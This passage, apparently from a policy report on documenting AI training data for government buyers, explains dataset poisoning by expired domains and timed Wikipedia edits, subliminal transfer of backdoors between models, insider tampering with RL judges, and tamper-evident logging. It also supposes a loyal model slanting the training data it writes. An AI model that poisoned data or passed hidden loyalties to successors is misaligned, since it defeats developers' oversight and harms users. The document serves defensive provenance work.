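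The website's owner may also have had nothing to do with the text. Websites carry readers' comments, guest articles and syndicated news, and an intruder can edit a page without the owner noticing. Even a genuine think tank might publish work that a foreign ministry commissioned. A "creator" field filled in from the page's byline records only the website's own account of who wrote the text.

If a domain was sold in January 2025, investigators need to know when each page was collected to separate pages collected before the sale from those collected after it. They would also need registration records or intelligence to learn about the sale.

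A page can also change between the time somebody lists it and the time somebody downloads it. Many large image datasets are only lists of addresses and captions, because storing the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training on such a dataset must download the images from those addresses. LAION-400M, released in 2021, lists about 400 million images. When researchers downloaded it in April 2022, about 175 million images no longer closely matched the originals on an automatic similarity measure. In the sites they sampled, the researchers found no sign of malice and many ordinary causes, such as domains that were up for sale.

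An auditor who received a list of web addresses from a vendor would have the same problem. Opening the sanctions article in 2026 would show the page as it is in 2026. To check what the model learned from, the auditor would need the vendor's saved copy, or a hash of it and a copy from someone else.

### Poisoning a dataset for $60

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (early 2023), the best-known study of these weaknesses, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues looked for cheap ways to guarantee that poisoned data would get into a training dataset. Many earlier papers had shown what such data could do, but they assumed that the attacker could insert it.

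Their first method, split-view poisoning, exploits datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. An attacker buys expired domains that appear on the list and replaces the images there. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the attacker's images instead of the harmless ones the maintainer saw when compiling the list. The team examined ten datasets and found that $60 a year would usually buy control of at least 0.01% of the images. One dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already lapsed.

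The researchers then checked whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the incoming requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

To test the effect of altered training data, researchers trained an image-recognition model on a modified copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. When they tried to make the model confuse one object with another, it mislabelled the chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat harmless images as explicit and succeeded for 90% of the targets.

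Their other method, frontrunning, targets datasets built from scheduled copies of a public website. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but training datasets use snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Wikipedia's software copied the articles in a predictable order, so the team could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would preserve the edit even if a volunteer removed it from the live site minutes later.

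The team estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. They based the estimate on past editing records because they thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia, and they acknowledged that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. Most of the other language editions they studied were easier targets. This is a particular concern for a ministry that works in a less common language, because models often depend more heavily on Wikipedia for such languages.

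Old snapshots can stay in use for years. The training data for Olmo 3, released in late 2025, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. A false sentence that remained in that copy would have been used in training even if volunteers had since corrected the article.

### What hashes fixed

A dataset's maintainer can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image with its address. The downloader then discards any image that does not match its hash. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program.

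A hash check rejects harmless edits as well as attacks. The team compared the original images from a 2018 dataset, Conceptual Captions, with the images at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other online images had changed, though resizing or compressing an image is enough to alter its hash. A developer who enforced the check would lose two-thirds of the dataset. LAION's maintainers made the check optional for this reason, and three newer datasets appeared without hashes even after the researchers had published their findings. Hashes designed to tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could craft a harmful image that passed.

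Hashes don't prevent frontrunning. If a Wikipedia snapshot already contains a malicious edit when it is hashed, the hash will still match. The researchers suggested delaying publication. On English Wikipedia, waiting a day for corrections rather than five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from about 50% to 90%. Copying articles in a random order over 24 hours would also help, because an attacker could no longer time an edit precisely. Neither measure would stop an edit that looked reasonable to volunteers.

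Ordinary web crawls are the hardest case because Common Crawl has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors or of an image dataset's maintainer, who looked at an original version. A hash can therefore only prove that a page has not changed since the crawler collected it.

### What has changed since 2023

The split-view attack is less of a threat to language models than to the image models the team studied. Language-model developers mostly download stored text from Common Crawl or crawl the web themselves, and then train on their own copy. The weakness returns whenever users of a published recipe have to fetch part of the data again. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that the chip maker Nvidia released training data for some of its Nemotron models with placeholders for text that users must run a script to download from other sources. Unless the script checks hashes, two users could end up with different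 data under the same name.

In other respects the threat has grown. The 2023 study found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack, but two years later Pliny's text reached a major model. Researchers in 2023 also tended to measure poison as a share of the dataset, with 0.01% as a common benchmark. Anthropic's experiment suggested that the number of documents matters more than the share, because 250 were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In a corpus as large as Olmo 3's, that would be about one document in 15 million, so an attacker may no longer need to buy a large part of a dataset. The experiment tested a simple backdoor, however, and doesn't show that 250 documents could create a sophisticated loyalty.

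### The joint government guidance of May 2025

Several governments have taken up these findings. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published advice on securing the data used in AI systems, together with the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (NSA, CISA and partner agencies, 2025). The advice is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that use AI in sensitive work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

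They recommend tracking where data came from in a signed database that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Anyone who revises a dataset should sign the new version. Before a training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate, and stop the run and investigate if the check fails. This would give considerable protection against an employee who quietly altered the sanctions article after collection.

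The advice on the original content of web pages is much weaker. The agencies repeat the 2023 study's conclusion that crawled data has no trusted editors and no original version to compare against. They suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a caption for an image only when the pair appears on many websites. This would make attacks harder, but it would also remove a lot of good text, since most original writing appears in one place. Deduplication, a common practice, often discards the evidence that a text appeared elsewhere, so a developer would have to count the copies before removing them.

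The agencies advise organisations that cannot check the data properly not to use web-crawled datasets until there are better ways to establish trust. A government buying a general-purpose language model could not follow that advice, because every leading vendor trains on web data, though a hospital training a small model could.

The agencies also urge buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a vendor's data contains no known compromised material. This requirement is achievable because it covers only known material, but a vendor could sign honestly while its corpus contained thousands of planted pages that nobody had discovered. The certificate would be more useful if the vendor had to repeat the check whenever somebody reported a new compromised source, which would require records of individual domains or documents.

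### What fully open training data makes possible

Ai2's models show how thoroughly a developer can document its data when it has no commercial reason to hide it. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text for pretraining, the mix used in training, the processing code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints. That is most of what an outsider would need to study the order in which the data was used in training. Ai2 continued this practice with Olmo Hybrid in 2026.

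The institute also built a search tool for this kind of data, OLMoTrace, which compares a model's answer with the 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in its training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It depends on an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

When a user asks for a trace, the tool starts at each point in the answer and finds the longest run of text that also appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the longer and more unusual runs, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely their subject matches the conversation. For most pretraining documents, the user can see the address of the original web page. In tests on 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.5 seconds. It ran on one rented server with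 40 terabytes of fast storage, which a government agency or a large vendor could easily afford.

An official who received a strange answer about sanctions could use such a tool to search the training data for its wording. But Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. Many sources may contain the same phrase, and the model's opinion may not have come from any of them.

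Later tests show the limits of word-for-word matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of computer code whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. Renaming breaks the matching text into short pieces that appear in many unrelated programs.

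Opinions may be even harder to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same approach on moral judgments by an OLMo 2 model. Of the text that matched the training data, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Some of the difference is because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it, but the tool still found very little matching text in the part a ministry would care about most.

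Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had a similar experience with Olmo 3. The model generated false claims that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. The documents the tool found shared phrases with the answer but had nothing to do with him.

The tool should work better for a backdoor with a fixed trigger. If investigators suspected that a certain phrase made a model misbehave, they could find every document containing that phrase in seconds, provided the record included the text itself. If it held only hashes, they could check only whether the vendor had used an exact copy of a document they already had, and a single changed comma would prevent a match.

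### How poor existing labels are

Most datasets are documented far less thoroughly than Ai2's. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI training data, examined more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly ones used for fine-tuning. It found that licences were missing for more than 70% of datasets on popular hosting sites, and that error rates exceeded 50%.

A licence does not by itself show where data came from, but choosing the right one requires knowing who made the data and on what terms. Mistakes this common therefore suggest that many uploaders did not know or did not check. These were also fairly small, named collections. If a vendor copied the hosting site's labels into a form for the government, any errors would become a permanent part of the signed record.

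Even careful developers leave gaps in their provenance records. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min first tried to trace the datasets and models behind one model by hand, but experts spent many hours without producing a reasonably complete account. They then built ModSleuth, an AI system that read the papers, dataset descriptions and code for four unusually well-documented releases, including Olmo 3. Across the four releases, it found a total of 1,060 confirmed links to and among the datasets and models behind them, including some that the original developers did not know about.

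Much of the evidence appeared in only one kind of document. A paper might describe a dataset in general terms, while the training code listed the exact files. Some released data differed from what the developers had used in training. ModSleuth could find only what somebody had published, so the true number of links is probably higher. This suggests that a government should ask vendors to generate provenance records automatically during processing, because nobody can reliably write them from memory afterwards.

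### Are the records worth keeping if nobody reads them?

Ai2's experience is strong evidence that document-level records are feasible. Frontier vendors have larger corpora, but they also have far more money and computing power, and the addresses, times and hashes take up little space compared with the text.

The more serious objection is that a buyer would learn almost nothing from the records. No government could read billions of entries. Software could look for suspicious addresses, but most websites are obscure and harmless, and an attacker can choose a respectable address. If a government told its vendors to use only well-known sites, it would exclude small think tanks and local newspapers but still allow Wikipedia and GitHub, where anyone can contribute. Checking the text of the pages would help little more, since no existing filter would reliably catch every poisoned page.

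This is a good argument against using provenance as a screening method, and a government would be mistaken to accept a model because its vendor had supplied a long list of web addresses. It is a weaker argument against keeping the list, which, like Bynum's inventory, becomes useful once somebody knows what to search for.

Suppose an intelligence service discovers in late 2026 that a foreign state bought 40 lapsed think-tank domains in January 2025. With document-level records, each vendor could search for pages collected from those domains after the purchase, and would find the sanctions article from 3 March. A domain-level record would not distinguish the planted pages from genuine ones from earlier years. If the vendor had recorded only "Common Crawl" as the source, nobody could tell which of the government's models were affected.

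If the article were found, the government would know which models to test first and on which subjects, though the finding would not prove that the article had changed any of them. The government could keep those models away from sanctions work while it tested them, and the vendor could remove the pages before training the next model. Retraining would rarely be a sensible first response, because base training alone took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips for the larger Olmo 3 model, and frontier models need far more.

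These benefits depend on somebody eventually exposing the attacker. A careful intelligence service might spread its text over hundreds of unconnected sites and never be caught, and then the records would not help. They are still worth their modest cost, mainly because nobody can create them later. The think tank's page may have changed or vanished by 2026, and Common Crawl's copy would not show what the vendor did with the page. If a government can get only one concession on web data, it should ask the vendor to keep the exact training text, with each document's address and time of collection, for as long as the model is in use.

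## Recording fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and model-generated data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to read. At a minute per pair, one reviewer could read the 37,000 foreign-policy pairs from the Virginia supplier in about 15 working weeks. At the same rate, 20 reviewers would need about a year to read the 2.25 million pairs behind the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, which is expensive but possible for a large vendor.

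The vendor needs different records for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, because web addresses and crawl dates reveal little about it. Contractors, employees and other models produce most of this data, and the vendor keeps it private, so outsiders have no public copy to compare it with. The people paid to work on the data are the best placed to slant it. In reinforcement learning, much of the data doesn't exist until training begins.

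### Examples and ratings from people

For each example that a person wrote, the vendor should record the writer (under a code, to protect privacy), the date, the supplier and any subcontractor, the instructions the writer followed, and every later edit and who approved it. The vendor should also record whether the writer used an AI model, because contractors paid per answer have an incentive to copy answers from a chatbot.

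The writer's code is most useful after somebody becomes suspicious. If investigators found ten slanted answers by one writer, they could use the code to find the other 900 that person wrote. An attacker could spread the work over many accounts, so the supplier has to know the real person behind each code.

For each rating, the vendor should also record the prompt, both answers, the model that wrote them, the order in which the rater saw them, and the rater's choice. It should keep rejected ratings too, because an insider could slant a dataset just by removing the ratings that didn't suit their aims.

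Raters' instructions deserve as much attention as their ratings. Suppose raters compare pairs of briefings on sanctions, with written instructions to prefer the better-supported one. In May a manager adds an instruction to mark down briefings that are "needlessly provocative" towards a certain government. The raters follow the instructions honestly, and each rating looks reasonable. A reviewer could discover the change only by comparing versions of the instructions or noticing that ratings shifted in May.

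Banerjee and Aarne recommend scrutinizing data from outside suppliers more closely and requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. They also want suppliers to prove that nobody has tampered with their data, perhaps with a record of everyone who handled it, but they say the methods for this need more research. For now, a vendor mostly has to trust what its supplier says about who wrote each part of the data.

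### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

A complete record of reinforcement learning has to cover the tasks, the environments, the graders that score the model's attempts, and the attempts themselves.

An environment is the setting in which the model works. For a question about sanctions, it might be a set of documents and a search tool. For a coding task, it might be a copy of a software project, with tests the model's code must pass. If an employee weakened one test so that code with a certain security flaw passed, training would reward the flaw every time the model produced it. The vendor should store each environment's files and software versions and record who changed them.

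Whether the grader is a program, a reward model or a judge model, the vendor should keep every version of its code, weights and instructions, and note when each was in use. Keeping only the final version isn't enough, because an insider could alter a grader for a week and then restore it.

The attempts, which researchers call rollouts, are harder to record. A vendor can hash a file of prompts before training, but not the attempts, because the model hasn't written them yet. What the model writes at the 500th update depends on how the previous 499 changed its weights. The vendor has to save the attempts as the model produces them. It can't count on recreating them later, since training on modern hardware does not normally give exactly the same result twice.

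### One update, step by step

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same prompt and learns from how they compare. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a standard version with eight attempts per prompt.

Suppose a vendor's model writes eight briefings in response to the prompt "Summarise the arguments for and against extending the sanctions." A judge model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 0.2. GRPO turns each score into an "advantage":

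advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

The best briefing gets (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.2 = +2, and the worst gets (0.2 − 0.5) ÷ 0.2 = −1.5. The two that scored 0.5 get zero, so they have no direct effect on training. Training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write briefings like the best one and less likely to write briefings like the worst.

Suppose that one of those average briefings subtly favours a foreign state. An employee adds a sentence to the judge's instructions, and the judge then gives that briefing 0.9 and the former winner 0.5. The slanted briefing's advantage rises from zero to +2. The prompt, the eight briefings, the average score and the spread of scores are all unchanged. A manifest of prompts would still match, and an engineer watching a chart of average scores would see nothing unusual. To find the cause, an investigator would need the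 judge's instructions and the score of each briefing.

The table lists what the vendor should save from this update.

| Entry | Contents in this example |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Hash of the weights just before the update |
| Task | The sanctions prompt, its source and who approved it |
| Environment | Any documents and tools the model could use, with their versions |
| Attempts | Full text of all eight briefings, any tool use, the sampling settings and the random seed |
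| Grader | The judge's name, version and hash; its full instructions; who last changed them and when |
| Scores | The judge's raw output and score for each briefing, and any score that other code later changed |
| Calculation | The average, the standard deviation, the eight advantages, the learning rate and other settings |
| Result | Hash of the weights after the update |

The entry for changed scores is easy to forget. In Kim and Choi's experiments, for example, a rule automatically gave any attempt in a forbidden format the lowest score in its group. Such rules are normal, but an insider could write one that penalised criticism of a particular government.

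A real update usually combines many prompts, so the record grows quickly. One pass through Olmo 3's roughly 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts, at eight attempts each, would produce about 840,000 attempts. Their text takes up little space compared with the weights. A model with 32 billion parameters fills about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it after each of 1,000 updates would take about 64 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne considered saving the weights, gradients and other internal values at every step, and concluded that storage would be a major bottleneck. A reasonable compromise is to save all the text, scores and settings, hash the weights at every update, and keep a full checkpoint occasionally.

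### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If a model wrote the training examples, reading all of them may not reveal what another model will learn from them. In a study first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences. They called this effect subliminal learning.

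Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researcher instructs a "teacher" model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards replies containing anything but correctly formatted numbers. The researcher fine-tunes a "student", a copy of the original model without the cat instruction, on the remaining lists, then asks for its favourite animal. The student often names cats more frequently than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

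Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject moves its weights toward the teacher's, so the student also picks up the preference for cats. The preference did not transfer when the two models came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

Later work suggests that more worrying traits than a love of cats can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names, so it had learned part of the backdoor. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Students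 trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone.

Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about how often this would happen in practice. They found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of all the weights, and disappeared when they trained everything. It also depended on context. In one test, a student named wolves about 50% of the time when it had the same general instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time without them, against 9% for the original model. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. The effect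 may therefore be too fragile to cause much trouble by accident, but an insider who controls the training settings could look for ones that produce it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student need to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026) reports no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and a Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none.

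Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though usually much less than between matching models. Among the students that beat every comparison model, the median rise in preference was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, and less than one point when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, matching models had no consistent advantage.

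Banerjee and Aarne wrote that the effect occurs only between models with the same base. That claim now looks too strong, although a common base is still a good reason for extra caution. The effect may also pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, and most training answers are prose.

### What to record about the model that wrote the data

A vendor might train its next model on 500,000 arithmetic exercises written by an older internal model. A reviewer could read all of them and find no fault. If the vendor later discovered that the older model had a hidden loyalty, the only sign in the exercises' record that they might be affected would be the name of the model that wrote them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the generating model for every synthetic example, partly because of subliminal learning.

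Besides the model's name, the record should include the exact version, a hash of the weights where the vendor has them, and the full instructions the model received. The instructions are needed because, in the cat experiments, they were the source of the preference, and the teacher model that preferred cats had the same name and weights as the ordinary model. A vendor that buys answers through another company's online service can't hash the weights, but it can save the version name, the date and the instructions.

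Data generated by a partly trained copy of the model needs the most care, because the model that generates it is almost identical to the one trained on it. Forethought describes an attacker who obtains the weights midway through training and uses them to design innocent-looking data that will push the model towards a particular loyalty. It suggests that companies add such data only after tracking and vetting its provenance.

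The vendor should also keep checkpoints from before and after each round of fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify traits a student model acquired by examining the change in its weights, without looking at the training data. This requires both checkpoints. The researchers tested the method on LoRA updates, and it may not work as well on other kinds of updates.

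### Judges can pass on traits too

A model can influence another model without writing any of its training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and a judge model instructed to love a certain animal picked the best and worst list. Each comparison recorded only which of the two lists the judge preferred. Training on these choices shifted the student's preferences towards the judge's animal, and training on the reversed choices shifted them away. The researchers calculated the choices from the judge's internal probabilities, so a judge that wrote out its verdicts might have less influence.

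Kim and Choi found the same kind of transfer in reinforcement learning, where the student receives only its own text and a set of scores. They tested 46 usable combinations of student, judge, animal pair and type of text, and established transfer in 17. The effects were tiny. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and the student's stated choices barely changed. The models were also small, with fewer than two billion parameters. But in separate tests, judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers did pass those tendencies on to the students' answers.

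The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. A vendor could therefore reduce the risk of transfer by choosing a judge from an unrelated family. A buyer could check that choice if the record included the judge's base model, but Bynum's amendment might not require that.

### How far back to trace the ancestry

A record of model ancestry should begin with every model that directly affected training, whether it supplied weights, wrote examples, scored attempts or filtered data. For each one, the vendor should name the base model and any other models known to have helped train it, then do the same for those models.

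The chain soon becomes long. Adhikesaven and colleagues found more than a thousand links behind four open releases. Software can handle a list of that size, but the vendor will eventually reach a model whose developer has published nothing. The vendor should then write "unknown" rather than leave the field blank, so readers can tell a missing answer from a claim that there were no earlier models. No chain will be complete, because the web now contains much text from models that nobody can identify.

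Some ancestor models deserve more effort to trace than others. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that hidden traits usually weaken when they pass to an unrelated model. Their main experiments followed a trait from one teacher model to one student model, so we don't know how quickly it would fade over several generations. A loyal model with enough ability could also renew that loyalty in its successor by deliberately slanting the training data it writes.

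Both points suggest that a vendor's own earlier models matter most. They are likely to share a base with the new model and, as with Claude Opus 5, to have written some of its training data. A rule that covered only foreign models would miss this route. If a chief executive had planted a loyalty in a model two generations ago, every ancestor in the record could still be American.

A vendor should trace its own models back to the first in the family and provide the training records for each. For outside models, it seems reasonable to require the vendor to name the base model and all known teacher models, and to accept "unknown" for anything earlier.

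### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of training their models on huge numbers of answers from American models. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. It is legal and common, but the American companies' terms forbid using it to build competing models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies said that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also said that Chinese companies bought access to the American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid who was asking the questions.

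Moonshot had already denied part of this. Its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said that K3's performance came from new architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model, according to a Chinese news report from July, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Randy Xia, an employee, wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 quoted him in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

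Neither reply fully settles the matter. A model can have an original design and still learn from another model's answers during fine-tuning. Two weeks is far too short to train K3 from scratch, but it could be enough for some late fine-tuning.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after the original R1 appeared. They may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, that researchers thought the claims about K3 lacked evidence. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) gives better support for the general claim that Chinese developers use US models to train their own, drawing on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

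China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). The ministry is right that American developers do it too. The Olmo 3 team openly trained its American model on answers from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. If the US agencies are right that R1 was distilled from American models, some of Olmo 3's training data derives indirectly from those models.

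This matters to government buyers because Chinese models are gaining users in the United States, as an Associated Press report carried by ABC News noted the day after the advisory. Suppose a contractor uses Kimi K3 to write training answers for a model it sells to a US agency, and lists K3 as an ancestor. If the accusation is true, the record still omits Claude Fable 5, and the contractor has no way to know that.

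A missing ancestor can cause problems even when it is American. If somebody later found a hidden loyalty in Fable 5, the agency would search its records for models descended from Fable 5 and miss the contractor's model. The agency might also be using Claude to check that model, believing the two were unrelated. The three US agencies also advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, to make the copied data less valuable. Some of those altered responses could reach the US government through a contractor's model.

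A vendor could use the same methods to hide a Chinese ancestor from an American buyer, and might have strong reasons to if the contract required American AI. A government should therefore make vendors sign a declaration that names every ancestor they know of and marks each uncertain one as unknown or disputed. A vendor could still lie, but if the truth came out, the government would have a clear breach of contract to act on.

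## How a tamper-evident log of the pipeline works

A vendor could keep detailed records of its data, judges and model ancestry, then rewrite them once investigators started asking questions. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect whether an entry has been changed or deleted. Keeping one is inexpensive even for the largest training runs, but it works only if somebody outside the company holds copies of a few short fingerprints of the log. It does not help outsiders detect entries that were false from the start or were never made.

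The main ideas are older than large language models. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for cases where the auditor does not trust the company that keeps it. Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same structure for its public logs of the certificates that browsers rely on to confirm that they have reached a genuine website. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes the second version of that system.

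### Chaining the entries

A vendor's log might have seven entries. Entry 4 records that the 37,000 foreign-policy pairs arrived from the Virginia supplier, and includes a hash of the file. Entry 6 records that a manager changed the instructions for the judge model used in reinforcement learning.

The simplest protection is a hash chain. The logging program hashes entry 1 to make the first link. For every later entry, it joins the previous link to the new entry and hashes the two together:

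link 4 = hash(link 3 + entry 4)

If somebody edits entry 4, link 4 changes, and so do links 5, 6 and 7, because each depends on the one before. An auditor who recorded the original link 7 can recompute the chain and see that the new link 7 is different.

The drawback is that the auditor has to read a lot. To prove that entry 4 belongs to the history behind link 7, the vendor must also hand over everything that came after entry 4, up to link 7. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach calculated that a proof for one random event would contain 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes, compared with about 3 kilobytes in their own design.

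### Combining the hashes in a tree

The log uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. The program first hashes each of the seven entries, giving hashes A to G. It then joins A and B and hashes the result to get AB. It does the same with the other pairs, then with the resulting hashes, until one hash remains, called the root. G has no pair in the first round, so the program joins it with EF in the second.

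```
                root
             /        \
         ABCD          EFG
        /    \        /   \
      AB      CD    EF     G
     /  \    /  \  /  \    |
    A    B  C    D E   F   |
    1    2  3    4 5   6   7
```

To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the vendor supplies the entry and three hashes: C, AB and EFG. The auditor hashes the entry to get D, combines D with C to get CD, combines CD with AB to get ABCD, and combines ABCD with EFG to get the root. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, the entry is in the log. This procedure, called an inclusion proof, does not show the auditor the other six entries.

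A consistency proof shows that the vendor has only added entries to the end of the log. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had three entries. That root was the hash of AB and C. The vendor now sends AB, C, D and EFG. The auditor combines AB with C to get the old root, then uses all four hashes to build the new one. Since AB and C went into both roots, the first three entries must be the same as before. If the vendor had edited entry 2, AB would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

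In the design by Laurie and colleagues, the program puts a zero byte in front of each entry before hashing it, and a one byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, a vendor could pass off the joined hashes A and B as an entry.

An inclusion proof does not show that an entry is the latest on its subject. If the vendor showed a ministry the judge's original instructions from entry 2, the proof would be valid even though entry 6 had replaced them. The ministry could find the replacement by reading the whole log, but Crosby and Wallach offer a quicker method. Each entry carries labels, and every hash higher in the tree also covers a summary of the labels below it. The ministry could then ask for every entry labelled "judge instructions" and confirm that the vendor had left none out. This works only if the vendor labelled the entries correctly when it logged them.

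### Signing the root and sending it to witnesses

The vendor signs each new root with a private key that only it should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so the vendor cannot later deny having issued that root. The signature protects a government against somebody else forging the vendor's log, but the vendor can still build a different tree and sign that too.

To detect tampering, outsiders have to hold the roots and compare them. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. In their design, anyone who adds an entry receives a signed root and must pass it to outside auditors at once, before the log's keeper can persuade that person to help change the entry. They mention that the keeper could also publish the roots in a newspaper.

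A more convenient arrangement uses witnesses, independent organisations that countersign each root. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes one for a public directory of encryption keys. Each witness stores only the latest root it has seen from a log. To get a new root signed, the operator sends it to the witness with a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof is valid. The directory needs signatures from two of its three witnesses, and collecting them takes less than a second. The witnesses are run by a team at Google, the privacy company Mullvad and Valsorda's own organisation.

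The witnesses for an AI vendor would not need to see any training data, because the roots and proofs contain only hashes. A competitor or a foreign agency could therefore be a witness. Somebody who received the hash of a short entry, such as "supplier: Acme Data", could guess the wording, hash the guess and see whether it matched. To prevent this, the vendor should add a long random value to each entry before hashing it.

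### Committing before training starts

If a vendor published its first root only after training, it could write the whole log then and leave out an embarrassing dataset. The resulting tree would still be consistent, and every hash and signature would be correct. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) warns that an operator can regenerate unprotected logs after training without leaving evidence.

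A vendor that publishes the dataset's root beforehand has to commit to its account of the data before it knows which parts anyone will question. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking outsourced training, requires roots for the starting model and the dataset before the run begins. It also fixes the training rules, so a checker can work out in advance which data each step should use. The design stores the roots on a blockchain and the large files elsewhere. A government would not need a blockchain, since witnesses can hold the roots just as well.

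The early root is also useful inside the company. In the pipeline that *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes, the training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result doesn't match the early root. If an employee swapped the 37,000 pairs after a colleague had approved them, fine-tuning would not start.

Reinforcement learning needs a different schedule because the model produces its attempts during the run. The vendor can commit to the prompts, the environments, the judge and its instructions before the run starts. It can then log the attempts and scores as each update finishes and send witnesses a new root every hour. Somebody could still alter attempts from the past hour without being detected, but not older ones.

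### Hashes are cheap, and the data costs more

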